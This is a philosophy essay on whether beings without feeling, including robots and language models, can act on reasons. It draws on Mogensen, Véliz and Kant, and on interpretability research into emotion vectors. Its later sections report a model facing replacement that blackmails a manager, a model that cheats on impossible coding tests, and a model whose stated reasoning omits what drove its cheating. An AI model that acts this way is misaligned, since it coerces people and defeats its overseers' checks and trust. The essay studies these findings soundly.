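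On a functional theory of desire, the Vulcan wants the owner to have his wallet simply because she is disposed to get it to him. But the theory also attributes desires to people whose behaviour makes no sense. The philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a man who turns on every radio he finds switched off. The man doesn't enjoy this, has no interest in the programmes and sees nothing good in it. His disposition explains why he reaches for the switch, but it doesn't give him a reason to turn the radio on.

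Quinn thought the radio man lacked a judgment that turning on radios is good in some way. Declan Smithies argues in *Hedonic Consciousness and Moral Status* that a being with no capacity for pleasure or displeasure has no moral status, and elsewhere he gives feeling a similar role in desire. On his view, the radio man lacks a disposition to have pleasant or unpleasant feelings about radios. Andreas Mogensen (2025), in *Once More, Without Feeling*, thinks that either addition would make the man intelligible. This seems right, since we would understand a man who enjoyed switching on radios, and also one who thought that a silent radio might make somebody miss a flood warning. The Vulcan resembles the second man. To act on a reason, she needs something more than a functional desire, but that could be a judgment.

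### Mogensen's Artemis

Mogensen imagines an alien or robot called Artemis who is autonomous, meaning that she governs herself. She reflects on what to do, forms reasonably accurate judgments about what is good or right, and acts on them. She knows enough about her options to choose sensibly, and nobody has manipulated her into having her values. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A being's life can go better or worse for it only if it has a capacity for affect.
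2. Artemis can be autonomous without a capacity for affect.
3. So Artemis could be autonomous even if nothing were good or bad for her.

Mogensen supports the first premise with the idea that what is good for a person cannot leave them emotionally indifferent. A lawyer may sincerely believe that life in a small town would be best for him, but if he becomes glum whenever he visits one, he is probably mistaken. Philosophers who think that knowledge is good for people whatever they feel about it will reject the premise, since Artemis knows things. Mogensen replies that she might have only degrees of confidence and no outright beliefs, and so no knowledge of the usual kind. Even if such an Artemis would be unusual, the conclusion requires only that she be possible.

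The second premise matters more here, because it conflicts with the affect thesis. Mogensen says that the burden of proof is on the premise's critics, since the description of Artemis does not mention affect. This argument is weak, because a description can imply something it does not mention, just as the definition of a flat triangle implies that its angles add up to 180 degrees.

Mogensen argues more successfully against particular theories that might make affect necessary for acting on reasons. According to Allan Gibbard, to think an act rational is to accept a norm that permits it, which requires a tendency to follow the norm and to speak up for it, but neither has to be felt. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum identify emotions with evaluative judgments, but only with judgments about certain subjects, made in a certain way, such as hastily. Artemis could make evaluative judgments slowly,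 and so without emotion. A Humean can also accept that she could act on reasons if a single state can be both an evaluative belief and a desire.

Several well-known theories allow that Artemis could exist. But Mogensen stipulates that Artemis's judgments guide what she does, which is exactly what a sentimentalist doubts, and describing such an agent doesn't show that one is possible.

### Whether autonomy requires consciousness

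Artemis could be conscious like a Vulcan, but nothing in her description requires it. Mogensen discusses several views on which her autonomy would imply that she is conscious. On global workspace theories, the mind consists of many specialised processes, and information becomes conscious when a central store makes it available to all of them. Artemis may need such a store to weigh all her reasons in a single decision. On higher-order theories, a mental state becomes conscious when the person is aware of it in the right way. Artemis must be aware of her desires in order to ask whether to act on them.

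Mogensen takes both arguments seriously but doubts that the match is close enough. Artemis might have a unified point of view without separate processes to unify. She might also be able to think about her desires without the inner perception that some higher-order theorists say consciousness requires.

Some philosophers hold that all thought gets its content from conscious experience. If so, a system without conscious experience could not act on reasons. But cognitive scientists routinely explain behaviour by representations that seem to have no connection with consciousness. Mogensen finds an argument from rationality more promising. People with blindsight can often guess correctly whether there is an object in a part of their visual field where they see nothing, but they don't seem justified in believing that it is there. If visual experience is part of what justifies beliefs based on sight,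 a robot without it has no justified beliefs of that kind and is not fully rational.

This is a plausible view of justification, but people often act on beliefs that nothing justifies. If the finder had only dreamed that the wallet was his, she would have been foolish to rely on the dream, but she would still have gone to the letterbox because she thought the wallet was his. A system could therefore fall short of Mogensen's demanding kind of autonomy and still act on reasons. None of these arguments requires affect, because a Vulcan could have a global workspace, think about her desires and see the wallet.

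### Véliz's moral zombies

Carissa Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, argues that algorithms cannot be moral agents because they are not sentient. A moral zombie behaves exactly as a moral person would but has no experiences, and Véliz thinks algorithms resemble one in some respects. The argument is roughly this:

1. A moral agent can act for moral reasons, which requires valuing things and understanding why they matter.
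2. A being that cannot feel pleasure or pain cannot value anything, or understand what it is to hurt someone.
3. Algorithms cannot feel pleasure or pain.
4. So algorithms are not moral agents.

Véliz uses "sentience" to mean at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, so the argument would exclude Vulcans as well as zombies. One of the two supports for the second premise is Hume's claim that beliefs alone cannot move people to act morally. His argument for this claim assumes that reason does not discover reasons for acting, and by his own principles, only experience could rule out a machine whose beliefs alone moved it to act.

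Véliz's other support is an example in which a person asks a moral zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. If the zombie has never felt pain, Véliz says, it is unclear whether it moves in response to that reason.

Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, replies that the zombie can know a lot about pain, including that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Someone who has never been a refugee can understand that being one matters morally. Véliz accepts that nobody needs to have had every kind of painful experience, but thinks a moral agent must have had some. Semler answers that we would need to know why this small amount of experience makes such a difference. He also admits that no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness.

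The zombie does seem to lack some understanding of a crushed foot. But the finder's reason for returning the wallet was that it belonged to someone else, and a being can understand ownership without having felt pain. Véliz could say that ownership matters only because losing things upsets people. The finder would then have had no reason to return the wallet to a rich man who would never miss it, though most people think she would have had one.

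Véliz also worries that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who build harmful ones will escape blame. This worry is a good reason to hold those people responsible, but it is not evidence about what algorithms can do. Treating an algorithm as a moral agent also need not excuse its makers, since a bank can be responsible for a fraud by one of its clerks even though the clerk is a moral agent.

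For Hume, an unconscious system has no passions because it perceives nothing, so its movements have causes but no motives. For Kant, a ticket machine that never cheats anyone does not have a holy will, because it recognises no law and wills nothing. If an unfeeling robot did recognise the moral law, Kant's derivation of respect would not apply to it, and he would need another argument that it must feel something. On a functional theory of desire, the robot can have desires, but so can Warren Quinn's radio man, who is disposed to turn on radios but sees nothing good in doing so.

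### Acting on a reason and conforming to it

In the *Groundwork* (4:397), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges a child the same as everyone else because honesty is good for business, not because duty requires it. Véliz makes a similar point about a robot that offers to carry a struggling person's shopping. She says the person's struggle is an instruction to the robot rather than a reason.

Following an instruction and responding to a reason can lead to the same act, so a test has to use cases in which they lead to different acts. Suppose a railway company uses a robot to handle lost property. If the robot just follows the rule "post wallets to the address inside", it will do what the finder did. Now suppose a wallet arrives with a police note saying that the man named on the card stole it. A robot following the rule would still post the wallet to him, whereas a robot that responded to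 ownership would look for his victim.

Semler requires something like this of any moral agent. It must be able to weigh competing considerations, and it must be true that it would have acted differently if the considerations had been different. For example, someone dividing money between two people should divide it differently on learning that one has stolen from the other.

This is not enough by itself, because the radio man would pass a simple version of the test by leaving a radio alone if it is already on. But he would not stop because somebody told him that a baby was asleep next door. A tester should therefore also offer the robot arguments and see whether good ones change what it does more than bad ones. Semler adds some signs of understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills, including following an explanation of why an act is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the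 right conclusion about a similar case.

A robot might pass all these tests because its makers had foreseen them. Véliz describes a programmer who tells a machine not to make people cry, as a stand-in for not making them suffer, and then has to add an exception for vaccinating children. This explanation would be less likely if the robot behaved well in many cases that nobody foresaw, but evidence from inside the machine would help more. If researchers could find where the robot represents whose wallet it is, change only that, and see the robot take the wallet somewhere else, they would know that ownership had influenced the decision. They would still not know whether the robot felt anything, but we do not need to know that about a person before saying that they acted on a reason.

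People now change what language models do by arguing with them, so Véliz's claim that an algorithm can only be programmed, not persuaded with good reasons, is no longer true of how algorithms behave. One of Véliz's examples is software that finds poor people to whom colleges can sell nearly worthless degrees, with no check on whether this is right. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, describe a user who asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 for features to keep young, lower-income gamers spending. The model listed the harms to these players in its written reasoning and refused. Training may have given it only a habit of refusing requests that mention gambling and poverty. Tests like those for the lost-property robot could help show whether that is the case.

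### Emotion representations in language models

Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude's developer, wanted to know why language models sometimes seem emotional. A language model first learns to predict text, most of it written by people, and further training then teaches it to write as a particular character, the assistant. For each of 171 emotion words, the researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion, without naming it. They recorded the model's internal activity, averaged it across the stories for each emotion, and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They call the resulting pattern for each emotion an emotion vector.

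The vectors responded to more than emotional words. In two messages that differed only in the dose, a user said they felt great after taking the painkiller Tylenol. The "terrified" vector was more active when the dose was a dangerous 8,000 milligrams than when it was 1,000.

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether the vectors affect behaviour by adding them to the model's activity or subtracting them. In one scenario, an earlier version of the model played an email assistant that was about to be replaced, and discovered that the manager in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. This rose to 72 per cent when the researchers added the "desperate" vector, and fell to zero when they added the "calm" one. In another test, the model had to write code that met requirements no honest solution could meet. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when the researchers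 suppressed the "desperate" vector and about 70 per cent of the time when they strengthened it.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) found similar emotion representations in nine small models from five families. Altering these representations changed the models' behaviour at every size tested.

In one run, added desperation led the model to cheat, but nothing it wrote sounded desperate. So a model's account of its reasons can leave out something that influenced it, much as the students who drank more Kool-Aid reported no change in mood. We therefore cannot assume that what the model wrote when it refused to help exploit gamers shows everything that influenced the refusal.

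### Why a functional role does not settle whether anything is felt

Sofroniew and colleagues call these patterns "functional emotions" and say they do not imply any subjective experience. The vectors look rather like a novelist's idea of a character's rage, which affects every sentence the character speaks but does not require the novelist to be angry. The same vectors are active for the user, the assistant and characters in stories, and they track the emotion relevant to the next few words, not a lasting mood.

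*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) argues that a model may inherit the relations between fear, anger and joy from human writing without having any such states of its own. Experiments that change a model's emotion vectors do not rule this out, because the model uses concepts of emotion to predict text, so altering those concepts should alter the text whether or not it has emotions. Emotions in living things reorganise attention, decision speed and motivation, but *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) argues that Claude's representations of emotion change its output without doing this. The lack of a lasting mood is weaker evidence against emotion, because a model can look back at earlier text whenever it needs to and so may not have to maintain a mood.

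The evidence about valence is harder to interpret. The main dimension along which the vectors differ closely matches people's ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. That alone doesn't show that the model has valence, since a weather map can represent Madrid as hot without being hot. But the vectors also affect what the model prefers. Adding the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity made it choose that activity more often, and adding the "hostile" vector made it choose the activity less often. According to Carruthers, this is part of what unfelt valence could do. A follower of Carruthers might therefore find valence in a model that feels nothing, but would first have to show that the model was evaluating the activity and not just associating it with happy text.

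*Functional Emotion Without Character* argues that better evidence of affect would be internal states that track the system's own history and circumstances and that human emotion concepts cannot fully explain. In one observation that comes close, Claude's "desperate" vector became more active during a long programming task when the model noted how much of its text budget it had used. But human writing often describes people running out of time, so the model could have learned the connection from that writing.

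### What could move a language-model agent

On a functional theory, a language-model agent wants a faulty program to work if it tries one fix, sees it fail and tries another. Whether the agent can act on a reason depends on whether its judgments respond to considerations in the ways the lost-property tests would measure.

Hume would probably say that emotion vectors are ideas of passions rather than passions themselves. He thought that in sympathy the idea of another person's passion can become so lively that it turns into the passion itself (*Treatise* 2.1.11.3). Nobody knows whether anything like this happens in a language model. If it does not, Hume would deny that the model has motives.

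Kant's account fits this case least well. In the blackmail runs, even without added desperation, the model sometimes expressed concern about the ethics of blackmail and did it anyway, so its will, if it has one, is not holy in Kant's sense of being unable to act against the moral law. Kant holds that a will that can act wrongly needs an incentive to act morally, and the only one he describes is a feeling, respect. If the agent feels nothing, a Kantian must either deny that it can act from duty or accept that recognising a duty can move it without respect. Intellectualists such as Reath could accept the second option more easily than affectivists.

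Researchers could also give such an agent the lost-property cases while suppressing its emotion vectors. If its decisions still followed who owned what, it would not need those vectors to respond to ownership. If they no longer did, a sentimentalist would still have to show that the vectors involve affect, and not just information about feelings that the agent needs to understand people.
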